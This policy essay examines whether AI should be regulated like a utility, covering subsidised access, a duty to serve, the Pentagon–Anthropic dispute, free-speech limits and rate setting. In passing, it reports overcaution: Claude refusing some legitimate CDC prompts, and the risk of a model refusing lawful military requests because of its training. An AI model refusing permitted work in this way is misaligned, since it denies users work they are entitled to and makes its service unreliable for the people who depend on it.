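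The federal government subsidised the construction of railways and in return got low rates for its own freight and passengers, according to Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure*. Farmers in towns with a single line got no such deal and paid as much as the railway could charge. If governments subsidise data centres, they would likewise have to write any benefit for ordinary users into the terms of the subsidy.

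Free-market writers object that governments should not provide access at all. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Welcome to the Machine* says the plan for free or cheap AI reflects a caretaker attitude, and argues that partnerships between government and industry tend to favour a few dominant firms. The rapid fall in AI prices lends this view some support, because a subsidy may buy people something they could soon have afforded anyway. The objection is weaker for people who lack an internet connection or the skills to use AI, because lower prices do not help them.

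Salvaggio's objection is strongest against a taxpayer subsidy to OpenAI. It is much weaker if AI companies fund guaranteed access themselves, roughly as telephone companies fund universal telephone service in the United States.

### How telephone companies pay for universal service

For most of the twentieth century, American regulators used a hidden subsidy to keep local telephone service cheap for households, letting AT&T charge more for long-distance calls and business lines. This worked only while customers had no choice of company, because a competitor without the same obligations could undercut AT&T's long-distance prices.

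The 1996 Act made the subsidy explicit. Telephone companies now pay a percentage of their revenue from interstate and international calls into the Universal Service Fund, and the FCC adjusts the percentage every quarter to cover the fund's costs. Most companies add the charge to their customers' bills. At a rate of 36%, for example, a customer with $10 of interstate service pays another $3.60.

The fund spends between $8 billion and $9 billion a year on four programmes:

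- **Poor households** get up to $9.25 a month off a telephone or internet bill in most of the country.
- **Rural areas** benefit from payments to companies that serve places where lines cost more than customers could reasonably pay.
- **Schools and libraries** get discounts of 20% to 90% on internet connections, with the largest going to the poorest areas.
- **Rural clinics and hospitals** get help with the cost of their connections.

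The levy has a serious weakness because it applies to telephone revenue but not broadband revenue, and people make fewer conventional calls every year. As telephone revenue shrank, the rate rose from under 6% in 2000 to more than a third in 2025. The Supreme Court upheld the fund that year because Congress had sufficiently limited what the FCC could collect and spend.

### What a guarantee of AI would have to define

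Frazier proposes something similar for AI. Every American would get a monthly allowance of tokens to spend with any certified provider, and the Treasury would negotiate bulk prices. The money would come from a levy on the revenue of frontier AI companies above a certain size, or from the existing Universal Service Fund.

The existing fund is a poor source of money for AI access, because anything moved to AI would come out of support for the connections people need to use it. New America reports that the US government has already halted or cut funding meant to close the digital divide. A levy on AI companies would have a stronger base because their revenue is growing. Congress would have to pass a law to create it, since the telephone levy covers only telecommunications.

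The cost depends mostly on which model people get. Suppose the government gave 250 million people, a little under the number of US adults, enough tokens to summarise ten short documents a day. The table uses OpenAI's list prices from autumn 2026 and the 3,000-word document priced earlier. The last column compares the total with the $177 billion a year that Menlo Ventures estimates businesses spend on deploying AI.

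| Model | Per person per month | Total per year | Share of $177 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.42 | $1.3 billion | 0.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $8.40 | $25 billion | 14% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $33.60 | $101 billion | 57% |

These figures are rough. A large buyer would get a discount and many people wouldn't use their full allowance, but a levy could reach only part of that business spending. Still, access to the small model would cost much less than the telephone fund does, while access to the best model would be very expensive. The cost of the middle option is close to the monthly discount that poor households get on their telephone bills, and limiting it to those households would cost far less than offering it to everyone.

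Congress would also have to decide whether the guaranteed model should improve. If it promised a fixed level of ability, the $25 billion cost would fall to about $2 billion after a year, based on Epoch AI's estimate that costs fall 13-fold a year. Lehane, however, wants everyone to have AI that keeps getting better, and the cost might never fall if the guarantee covered each new model.

How good the guaranteed AI should be depends on why people need it. If a tenant needs help understanding an eviction notice, a cheap model that explains it correctly is enough, even if her landlord has a better one. But if she loses because the landlord's lawyer has a better model, only a similar one will help her, and OpenAI's proposal does not offer that. Telephone subsidies never raised this problem, because a poor household's telephone could reach the same people as a rich one's.

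The size of the allowance is hard to set. Frazier would measure it in tokens, but the cost would then depend on which model each person chose. A dollar allowance would fix the cost and still let people choose their model, but it would need regular adjustment as prices fall and people start using AI for longer tasks.

### Free tiers and access bought by governments

Free tiers already give many people basic access without a levy or an eligibility test. Paying customers and investors cover the cost, and companies gain users who may later subscribe. But the companies choose the model and the limits, and can change either at any time. Altman's warning in March that scarce computing power would go to rich people applies especially to users who pay nothing.

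*Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues, 2025) predicts that companies will restrict free access as demand for energy and computing grows. It argues that the law should recognise access to AI as a civil right, which the EU's AI Act does not guarantee. The forecast starts from an extreme case in which almost 1.5 billion phones each send 60 requests a second, and it gives little weight to falling costs. But the legal point is sound, because the EU regulates the safety of AI systems without requiring anyone to supply them, although its telecommunications rules treat adequate broadband as part of universal service.

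A government can also buy access directly. In 2025, Estonia began AI Leap, a programme with OpenAI and other companies to give upper-secondary pupils an educational version of ChatGPT. The same year, the Guardian reported that a British minister and Altman had discussed a plan to give the whole country ChatGPT's paid version, which could have cost as much as £2 billion, but the plan did not go ahead.

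Buying in bulk gives a government bargaining power that a household lacks, and the contract can set the quality of service for several years. But the contract can also tie a generation of pupils to one supplier. Frazier criticises Altman's idea of "Universal Basic Compute", under which every citizen would get a share of a future OpenAI model, for giving a single private company too much control. An allowance that people could spend with any provider would avoid this problem, and companies would still have to compete for the publicly funded users.

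## Could AI companies be required to serve every customer?

Money to pay for AI is of little use to someone every provider refuses to serve. An electricity company cannot turn away a household because it dislikes the customer, but AI companies reserve wide powers to refuse customers, limit what they may ask for and close their accounts. A legislature could restrict those powers by imposing a duty to serve. The effect of that duty would depend heavily on its exceptions, since even the oldest carriers and utilities could refuse some people.

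### What an electricity company must do

An electricity company with a duty to serve does not ask what its customers want the electricity for. It charges by the kilowatt-hour whether the electricity runs a ventilator or a forger's printer.

A utility may disconnect a customer who doesn't pay, but normally must warn them first. Sitaraman, in *Deplatforming*, a 2023 history of how American carriers and utilities have excluded people, notes that the Supreme Court in the 1970s required notice and a chance to object. In Massachusetts, utilities may not cut off a home's heating between 15 November and 15 March. Some regulated companies also need permission to stop serving a place. The Interstate Commerce Commission, for example, could prevent a railway from closing its line to a city.

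Still, the duty to serve has always had exceptions. Nineteenth-century innkeepers could turn guests away when the inn was full, and a steamboat could refuse a suspected thief. In 1858 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin let a gas company with a local monopoly set conditions for its customers as long as they were reasonable, and the judges examined the conditions themselves. In 1909 the Supreme Court of Iowa sided with a telephone company that had cut off a man for interrupting his neighbours' calls on a shared line, sometimes with indecent language. The company had published its rules and warned him.

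Courts disagreed about whether companies had to serve customers who used the service to break the law. One court reasoned that a railway could not refuse a passenger even if its staff believed he was travelling to commit an offence. The judges feared that a carrier responsible for its customers' conduct would become a censor of their morals. But in 1940 a federal court in Ohio held that the telegraph company Western Union had to cut off a customer who was sending racing information to illegal bookmakers. Under current federal law, a telephone company does not have to investigate its customers for illegal gambling, but if a law-enforcement agency notifies it of such use, it must end the service after giving the subscriber reasonable notice.

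### What AI companies reserve the right to do

AI companies decide for themselves which uses of their models to prohibit. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) compared the policies of 30 developers as of April 2024 and found 127 different restrictions. Anthropic's policy contained 69 of them, OpenAI's contained 46, and the shortest, from an institute in the United Arab Emirates, contained six. All 30 developers prohibited illegal content, 26 prohibited misinformation or disinformation, nine banned political uses such as campaigning, and eight restricted medical advice.

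A company can limit requests from a customer who breaks these rules, or close that customer's account. Klyman found that developers alone decide what is acceptable and rarely disclose how they enforce their policies. They can also change the rules when they like. In January 2024, OpenAI reportedly deleted a line that had banned "military and warfare" uses.

Even customers who break no rules can have requests refused, because developers train their models to decline some requests and may add software that filters others. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the standard commercial version of Anthropic's model Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*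 (2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic also restrict service by location. Their published lists of supported countries have left out China and Russia. Since September 2025, Anthropic has also refused companies elsewhere that are more than half owned by firms based in excluded countries. Providers limit how much each customer can use in a given period, and may tighten the limits when computing power is short.

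Finally, most developers restrict customers who compete with them. Of the 30 policies, six banned training other models on the developer's output, and another 16 banned using the model to build any competing service.

### The case for a duty

Businesses have begun to depend on a few AI suppliers. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers* cites Menlo Ventures' estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had almost 90% of the business market at the end of 2025. A firm that relies heavily on one of them may need months to switch.

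An AI company can cut off a customer's access within days. In June 2025 Varun Mohan, then chief executive of the coding company Windsurf, said Anthropic had withdrawn nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to several Claude models with less than five days' notice. News reports at the time said OpenAI was buying Windsurf. Anthropic may have had good commercial reasons not to supply a rival, but it did not have to defend them to anyone. A utility would have had to give a reason that a regulator could check.

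The other worry is AI companies' power over what people may ask their models. A columnist in The Blaze, a conservative outlet, warns that these companies could build political bias into their models and affect public debate on a larger scale than social media companies have. People of any political view might object if a developer banned the use of its models for campaigning, since campaigning is lawful and necessary in a democracy. If every leading developer adopted the same ban, a campaign could not avoid it by switching from one to another.

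In 2024, a customer turned away under the ban could go to another developer. Google, Meta and Amazon had no such ban, and the largest developers' policies differed considerably. Open-weight models are another option for work they can do well, although some have their own restrictions. The argument for a duty to serve every customer would become much stronger if the leading companies' rules grew more alike or if governments restricted open models.

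A duty to serve would get the customer an account, but the model could still give slanted answers or decline to answer.

### The case against

An electricity company only supplies power, while an AI company's models do much of the customer's work themselves. If a customer asks for a program that steals passwords, the company's machines write it. If the customer tells an AI agent to break into a hospital's network, those machines may carry out the attack. A company that had to accept every request would therefore take part in some of its customers' crimes. In this respect, an AI company is more like a chemist or programmer for hire, who doesn't have to accept every job, than like an electricity company.

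Limiting the duty to lawful uses would not fully solve this problem, because the law often punishes an act without banning the help that made it possible. For example, it may be legal to ask how to grow a dangerous microbe and illegal only to try to use it as a weapon. A provider that had to help until the customer broke the law might be unable to refuse until the damage was done. It also cannot easily tell who is asking, for example whether a question about a drug's fatal dose comes from a nurse or a poisoner.

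Some restrictions protect the customer. Klyman points out that rules against self-harm content make little sense if the user is responsible for enforcing them, because a person who turns to a model in a crisis is badly placed to do so. An unconditional duty to answer would stop the company from protecting that person.

These are strong reasons against making AI companies serve everyone for every purpose, but they do not justify every restriction the companies have adopted. The danger of helping someone build a weapon, for example, is no reason to close an account without explanation or to refuse to help a candidate write a leaflet.

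### A duty with published exceptions

Sitaraman describes the American tradition as "reasonable deplatforming", in which a carrier or utility could exclude a person or activity if it had a good reason and followed a fair procedure. An AI law could follow the same pattern. Companies would have to accept customers on published terms, the law would list the permitted reasons for refusal, and someone outside the company could review its decisions.

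The EU's AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose models to disclose their acceptable-use policies to the EU's AI Office and to firms that build the models into their own products. But Klyman notes that the Act does not require providers to restrict any particular use or to enforce those policies.

The table applies the older rules to AI companies' current practices. The last column gives the probable result if a regulator followed those rules closely.

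| AI company's practice | Closest rule for carriers and utilities | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| Closing unpaid accounts | Disconnection after notice | Allowed |
| Limiting use during a shortage | A full inn could refuse guests | Allowed if the limits are fair |
| Excluding some countries | The duty covers a defined service area | Allowed |
| Refusing help with weapons or malware | Carriers could refuse dangerous goods | Allowed |
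| Banning political campaigning | Carriers could not refuse people as merely "undesirable" | Hard to defend |
| Closing an account without warning | Telephone companies usually had to warn first | Allowed only in urgent cases |
| Refusing competitors | Precedents conflict | Depends on the reason |

Steamboat and stagecoach companies could refuse passengers who meant to harm their business. In 1835 Justice Joseph Story let a steamboat company turn away a man who planned to sell carriage rides to its passengers. But a court later ordered a Maryland telephone company allied with Western Union to serve a rival telegraph company on equal terms.

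Recent proposals for AI follow the telephone case. Brookings' *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* argues that a provider should not be able to cut off a customer for competing with it in another market. *AI Neutrality* (2026) would require providers to stay neutral when they supply models to other businesses. A blog post, *LLMs should be common carriers* (2026), goes further. Companies could charge what they like, but customers could use the output for any lawful purpose, including distillation (training one model on another's answers). The post compares a ban on distillation to a telephone company forbidding its customers to build a competing service over its network.

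AI differs from telephone service in that a customer can use a large enough collection of a model's answers to give another model some of its abilities, whereas making calls doesn't help anyone build a telephone network. A regulator could therefore reasonably let AI companies ban customers from training rival models on their answers, while striking down broader bans on competition. Under that rule, an AI company could not refuse to serve a firm because it sells a rival word processor.

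An agency would find it harder to review refused requests than closed accounts. Models refuse far more requests than it could examine, and a user can often rephrase the question or try another model. Losing an account is rarer and does more harm. In 1897 a federal court made a similar distinction for the mail. It accepted that the Post Office could exclude fraudulent letters, but held that stopping all of a man's mail deprived him of property without due process. A right of appeal for AI customers could likewise start with closed accounts.

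In an emergency, a provider would also need to be able to suspend a dangerous customer immediately and defend the decision later. Telephone law has allowed something similar. In 1982 a federal appeals court upheld a company's decision to cut off a subscriber without a hearing, after he had ignored a formal warning to stop making abusive calls.

Publishing the exceptions is risky because people who know exactly what triggers a refusal can more easily avoid it. To reduce that risk, a company could publish the rule but show its detection methods only to the regulator. The loss of privacy is harder to avoid. Companies often have to monitor conversations closely to enforce their policies, as Klyman notes, whereas an electricity company can protect its network without knowing what a household is doing. AI companies already do this monitoring, but a law that relied on safety exceptions would make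 the practice harder to forbid.

A duty to serve every customer looks workable for accounts. But it would give the government more say over what AI companies may refuse to do, and the government is one of their largest and most demanding customers.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic gave them looser terms than it gave commercial customers, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

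On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until the 27th to agree. If it refused, he said, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop other agencies and the department's partners from working with it. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private companies' production for national defence, to make the company supply Claude without the restrictions.

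Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. In March Hegseth formally designated the company a risk under two laws that let the department exclude suppliers to protect its systems from threats such as sabotage. Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts, which reached opposite conclusions.

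In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, that it had denied Anthropic a fair procedure, and that the company did not meet the law's definition of a supply-chain risk. The two limits existed only in the contract. According to undisputed evidence, once the department had deployed a model, Anthropic could not change it, shut it down or see what the department asked it.

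On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for seeing continued use of Claude as a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the retaliation claim and took seriously the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She had called the department's actions "spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, according to Whitford (2026) of the legal news service MLex.

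The majority's fear of interruption resembles utility law's concern for continuity of service. The evidence in California makes it hard to believe that Anthropic could switch Claude off mid-operation, but it does not rule out Claude refusing a request because of its training, without anyone at Anthropic intervening. The public-health agency encountered such refusals, though it was using the commercial version rather than the one built for national-security work.

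The dispute was still ongoing in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic had asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably agree, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

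Unless it does, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own supply chain. The California judgment, as issued, blocks the wider bans on other federal agencies using Claude and on contractors doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

### A customer's demand and a general duty

The Pentagon wanted to use AI for any lawful purpose without asking the supplier, much as a customer can use electricity. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that supported the government in court, defended this demand. It accepted that a company may decline the government's business, but argued that a company cannot expect to keep "a private veto over lawful operations" once it is embedded in military systems.

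Unlike this demand, a general duty to serve would come from a law and protect every customer, including people the government dislikes. An independent body would decide which exceptions were reasonable, whereas the Pentagon, a party to the dispute, judged Anthropic's limits itself.

When a utility wrongly refuses a customer, the regulator orders it to supply the service. The Pentagon instead penalized Anthropic by ending its own purchases and trying to stop others from buying too. Only the threat to use the Defense Production Act resembled an order to serve. Judge Lin observed that this threat was inconsistent with the designation, because it would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, while the designation treated the company as a danger.

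The Pentagon also had alternatives, whereas a duty to serve mainly protects customers who cannot leave, such as a household with one electricity supplier. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that in mid-June, just after an export-control order led Anthropic to withdraw two models, the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work away from Claude.

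If Anthropic had been under a duty to serve every customer, with exceptions that an independent body could review, its two limits might have fared differently. It opposed using Claude in lethal autonomous warfare mainly because it thought the model was not reliable enough and mistakes could be grave. That is similar to a utility's reason for refusing an unsafe connection, and a reviewer could check it against evidence.

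Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance was also partly about reliability, because Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. But the company also believed that AI allows forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. That may be true, but it is an argument for changing the law, and utilities cannot normally refuse a customer because they think a lawful activity should be illegal. A general duty to serve might therefore have helped the Pentagon on surveillance, though it would not have allowed the Pentagon to punish Anthropic for criticising it.

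### The free-speech objection

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to ban it. If an AI model's answers are its developer's speech, a law that requires the model to answer may be unconstitutional.

The most important precedent is *Moody v. NetChoice*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2024. Florida and Texas had passed laws that limited the ability of large social media companies to remove or demote users' posts. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not properly considered everything the laws covered. But the majority explained that a company expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts in a feed, and that a state may not interfere with those choices just because it wants a better balance of opinions.

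A developer could argue that its case is stronger because its model composes an answer instead of arranging what others have written. Anthropic, for example, told the Pentagon that giving up its essential limits would contradict its "deeply held values". TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that there is no good reason to doubt that the words a model strings together are speech, and that the Constitution protects speech precisely because it is powerful.

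The difficulty is that no person at the company chose the model's words. A social media company can write a rule against certain posts and apply it to posts that already exist, but an AI developer does not know exactly what its model will say. In *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett similarly questioned whether a company that lets an AI tool decide which posts are hateful has made an expressive choice of its own. The majority also left open how the First Amendment applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour.

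A mother sued the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide, and the company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of a federal court in Florida said she was not prepared to hold at that early stage that the output was speech, and she let most of the lawsuit continue. A news report reposted by providence.root.sx overstates this decision, saying she found that language models "are not speech". The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court never finally decided whether the output was speech.

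Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic does not settle the matter either, because it protected the company's own public statements about AI and did not depend on whether Claude's answers are speech.

The objection therefore applies most strongly to laws about what a model must say. A law that made companies open accounts on equal terms, give notice before closing them and hear appeals would look more like the rules for telephone companies. The *Moody* majority suggested that delivering private messages may involve less expression than curating a feed. Reviewing a company's ban on political campaigning would be riskier, because a regulator that struck down the ban would be ordering the company to help write political messages it had chosen not to produce.

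## How would a regulator set the price of AI?

A duty to serve has little effect without rate regulation, in which a public body sets or approves prices. In the usual American method, cost-of-service regulation, a utility commission works out what the service costs to provide, adds a return for investors, and sets prices that should bring in the total.

### From costs to a price

Commissions express the method in a short formula:

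R = O + D + T + rB

- R is the allowed revenue, the amount that prices should raise in a year.
- O is operating cost, such as wages, electricity and rent.
- D is depreciation, the share of the equipment's purchase price that this year's customers pay.
- T is taxes.
- B is the rate base, the value of the investment that customers have not yet paid off, and r is the return the commission allows on it.

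The company recovers its operating costs without a markup. Its profit comes only from the last term, so profit depends on how much the company has invested, not on how much it sells or how good the service is.

The company begins a rate case by filing its accounts for a "test year", usually a recent one. The commission's staff and groups of customers then challenge the figures, and the commission strikes out costs that it finds wasteful or unrelated to the service. It chooses r by looking at what investors could earn elsewhere at similar risk. It then calculates R, splits it among classes of customers, such as households and factories, and divides each class's share by its expected sales to get a price. That price normally stays in force until the next case, and until then the company bears the loss if it sells less or spends more than expected.

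Suppose an AI company has operating costs of $30 billion a year and pays $2 billion in taxes. It has just bought $100 billion of chips and buildings, which it writes off over five years, so depreciation is $20 billion a year. The commission allows a 9% return on the $100 billion, which is $9 billion. Allowed revenue is therefore $30 billion + $20 billion + $2 billion + $9 billion = $61 billion. If the company sells 30 billion units of a million tokens each a year, the price is about $2.03 per million tokens.

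Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones matter.

| Assumption | Allowed revenue | Units sold | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $61 billion | 30 billion | $2.03 |
| Return of 12% | $64 billion | 30 billion | $2.13 |
| Equipment written off over three years | $74.3 billion | 30 billion | $2.48 |
| Three times the volume, same costs | $61 billion | 90 billion | $0.68 |
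| Three times the volume, operating costs triple too | $121 billion | 90 billion | $1.34 |
| A third less volume, same costs | $61 billion | 20 billion | $3.05 |

The useful life of the equipment and the volume of sales affect the price far more than the return, which utility lawyers spend much of a rate case arguing about. Raising the return from 9% to 12% here adds only ten cents. An electricity company might write off a power station over 40 years. If the AI company could do the same with its equipment, its yearly depreciation would fall from $20 billion to $2.5 billion.

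As the last row shows, the formula raises the price for the remaining customers when others leave. An electricity company can usually charge the higher price because households have no other supplier, but an AI company that raised its price from $2.03 to $3.05 after losing a third of its sales would probably lose even more sales.

### The lowest price a commission may set

A commission cannot simply order a company to sell at a loss. The U.S. Supreme Court set the modern limit in *Federal Power Commission v. Hope Natural Gas Co.* (1944).

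Hope sold gas from West Virginia to companies in neighbouring states. The Federal Power Commission ordered it to cut its charges by at least $3.6 million a year. The commission had calculated a rate base of about $33.7 million from what Hope had spent, less depreciation, and allowed a return of 6.5%. Hope argued that its property was worth $66 million and that it should earn 8% on that.

The Court upheld the order, judging it by its overall effect on the company and leaving the choice of formula to the commission. It said the return to shareholders should be "commensurate with returns on investments in other enterprises having corresponding risks", and high enough for the company to keep its credit and attract capital. Courts have since treated this return as the constitutional minimum for regulated companies.

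The judges also explained that a commission cannot base prices on the market value of the business, because that value itself depends on the prices investors expect the company to charge. Investors valued Anthropic, for example, at $965 billion in May 2026, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra. A 9% return on that sum would be about $87 billion a year, more than the $68 billion the company would take in over a year at its third-quarter rate of sales. A commission that started from historical cost would allow a tiny fraction of that return. The shares would lose most of their value, which is permissible under *Hope* as long as the company can still operate and raise money.

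Under *Hope*, regulators need not make customers pay for every failed investment. In *Duquesne Light Co. v. Barasch* (1989), the Court upheld a Pennsylvania law that kept the cost of cancelled nuclear plants out of electricity prices, even though the companies had been prudent to plan them. An AI company might have the same dispute over a failed training run or a data centre it never used. In a 1945 case about a declining San Francisco streetcar company, the Court held that the Constitution does not entitle a company to recover value destroyed by economic forces. An AI company that lost its customers to a better model therefore could not demand prices high enough to rescue it.

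Investors in AI take more risk than investors in a water company, so *Hope* would probably entitle them to a higher return. A regulator would find it hard to judge how much higher, because few comparable companies exist and their prospects change within months.

### Two companies' accounts

Anthropic, a leading AI company, made detailed figures public in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned share sale, which it filed on 26 October. An amendment a week later added third-quarter figures. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million that quarter. At that rate, its annual revenue would be close to the invented company's $61 billion.

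OpenAI has published less. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports third-quarter revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, excluding $2.6 billion in share-based pay. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* summarises an audited OpenAI statement that reached the press, which shows 2025 revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion.

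The table shows how much revenue would have to change to equal operating costs, with nothing added for investors. It assumes customers would buy as much as before.

| Accounts | Revenue | Operating costs | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $17.5 billion | +3% |
| The same, without donation charges | $17.0 billion | $15.5 billion | −8% |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026, without pay in shares | $10.0 billion | $20.9 billion | +109% |
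| The same, with pay in shares | $10.0 billion | $23.5 billion | +135% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | $34.0 billion | +160% |

Anthropic's two rows differ because of $2 billion in non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Commissions often argue about whether customers should pay for a utility's charitable giving, and in this case prices would go up or down depending on the answer.

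Anthropic also attributed the loss to $5 billion of computing power that it rented at short notice, for much more than it pays under its long contracts. A commission could ask whether good planning would have avoided some of that cost. But reserving more capacity in advance would have risked paying for capacity that went unused, so in hindsight a commission could call almost any quantity too much or too little. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, puts seven of Anthropic's computing contracts at $630 billion and notes that the company cannot cancel about 70% of that amount, even if it does not use the capacity.

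The formula also fits Anthropic badly because the company rents most of its computing power. It spent only $482 million on equipment and other capital goods in the first half of 2026. Rent is an operating cost and earns no return. If Anthropic's rate base were $2 billion, a 9% return would be $180 million a year, or about 1% of one quarter's revenue. Investors would have little reason to put more money in. A commission could treat long leases as if Anthropic owned the equipment, but the rent already includes the cloud companies' profits, so customers might pay for the same capital twice.

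Close to half of OpenAI's 2025 costs went to Microsoft, which is also one of its investors. In *Smith v. Illinois Bell Telephone Co.* (1930), the Supreme Court dealt with a similar arrangement, in which a local telephone company bought equipment from a manufacturer controlled by its parent, AT&T. The Court wanted findings on the manufacturer's profits, because a regulated company could otherwise overpay an affiliate and pass the cost on to customers. Microsoft is not OpenAI's parent, but a commission would still want to see their contract, and might end up examining Microsoft's cloud costs even though it does not regulate Microsoft.

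### Which tokens, and whose costs?

A single price of $2.03 would not suit a company that sells several models. According to Sacra, Anthropic charges $2 per million input tokens for Sonnet 5.5, $4 for Opus 5.5 and $10 for Fable 5.1, and five times as much for output. A commission would have to decide how much of the difference in price reflects cost and how much reflects what customers are willing to pay.

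A regulator would also have to check quality. If the law fixed the price of a token, a company could save money by quietly replacing the model with a smaller one, or earn more by letting the model produce longer answers. Electricity regulators have an easier job because engineers can measure voltage. An AI regulator would need its own tests, and companies would have a reason to train models to do well on them. Pricing each completed task would avoid rewarding long answers, but someone would have to decide whether the task was complete. A price per token also would not cover subscriptions, which bring in about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue.

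Training costs cause the most difficulty. A company trains a model once and then serves millions of customers with it, so no customer causes any particular part of the training cost. Suppose a company spends $11 billion on training. It sells 20 billion units from a small model, which cost $0.10 each to serve, and 2 billion units from a large one, which cost $4 each. It needs $21 billion to cover its costs, and both rules below raise that amount.

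| Rule for sharing the training cost | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| The same amount for every token | $0.60 | $4.50 |
| In proportion to the cost of serving | $0.21 | $8.40 |

Under the first rule the small model costs nearly three times as much as under the second, while the large model costs little more than half as much. Neither rule is the correct one. Telephone regulators had the same problem with the wire to a customer's house, which carried both local and long-distance calls. In *Smith* the Supreme Court required them to divide the cost between the two using reasonable measures. It didn't require an exact answer, and how to divide the cost then became a political decision.

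A commission would struggle even to measure how much Anthropic spends on training. Sacra reports that the company spent $9.86 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, but that sum covers more than answering customers' requests, so it doesn't show what a token costs to serve. In *Anthropic*, an analyst's note from June, before the prospectus came out, Rolfes (2026) estimated gross margins of 15% to 25% on heavy users who connect their own software to the models, and more than 60% on light subscribers. By those estimates, a light user who pays $20 a month costs less than $8 to serve. A commission that made every class of customer contribute equally would cut that user's bill and raise the price for large businesses.

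A commission would also have to decide when customers should pay for training, since much of the computing a laboratory buys today goes into models it has not yet released. Many commissions keep a power station out of the rate base until it is in service, so that customers do not pay for electricity they cannot yet use. If a commission treated training the same way, the company would record the cost as an investment and recover it after release. If the commission treated training as an operating cost, current customers would pay for a future model. The commission would have to choose one method and keep to it so that customers did not pay twice. Hope Natural Gas had charged about $17 million, much of it for drilling wells, to operating expenses in earlier years, and later wanted to add that sum to its rate base. The Federal Power Commission refused because customers had already paid it.

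### A product that changes during the hearing

Illinois law gives the state's commission about eleven months to decide a contested rate case. The cost of a given level of AI ability would fall by about 90% in that time, at the yearly rate Epoch AI has measured. *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models six months old or less. By the time a commission issued its order, customers would have switched from most of the models in the case to newer ones.

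The test year would be just as out of date. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was twelve times what it had been a year earlier. Suppose the invented company charges $2.03, and its volume and operating costs both triple before the next rate case. It would collect $183 billion against costs and a fair return of $121 billion, and the $62 billion difference would be more than all the revenue the commission had meant to allow.

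Regulators have ways to shorten the delay. They can base prices on a forecast instead of a past year, adjust prices automatically when certain costs change, or order refunds. These methods work well for an electricity company whose sales grow by 2% a year and whose main uncertainty is the price of fuel. For AI, a forecast would be little better than a guess, and the company would know much more than the commission about its next model.

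Fast-ageing equipment makes the problem worse. If a commission spreads the cost of chips over too many years, prices are low at first, but customers later pay for machines nobody wants to use. At the recent rate of improvement, a chip bought four years from now would do roughly five times as much work per dollar as one bought today. A rival that bought only new chips could then undercut the regulated company, which would still be charging customers for its old ones. American telephone companies ended up in this position in the 1980s, after regulators had kept bills down by assuming that switches and cables would last longer than they did.

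Natural gas regulation shows what can happen when a commission tries to price a changing product from many sellers. In 1954 the Supreme Court held that the Federal Power Commission had to regulate the prices that independent producers charged for gas entering interstate pipelines. The ruling covered thousands of producers, each with different wells and costs. By 1960 the commission estimated that even with three times the staff it would not catch up with its cases until 2043. It stopped setting prices company by company and set one price for each producing area. In the 1970s those prices turned out to be too low. Producers preferred to sell inside their own states, where the federal limits did not apply, and other states ran short. Congress began to remove the controls in 1978.

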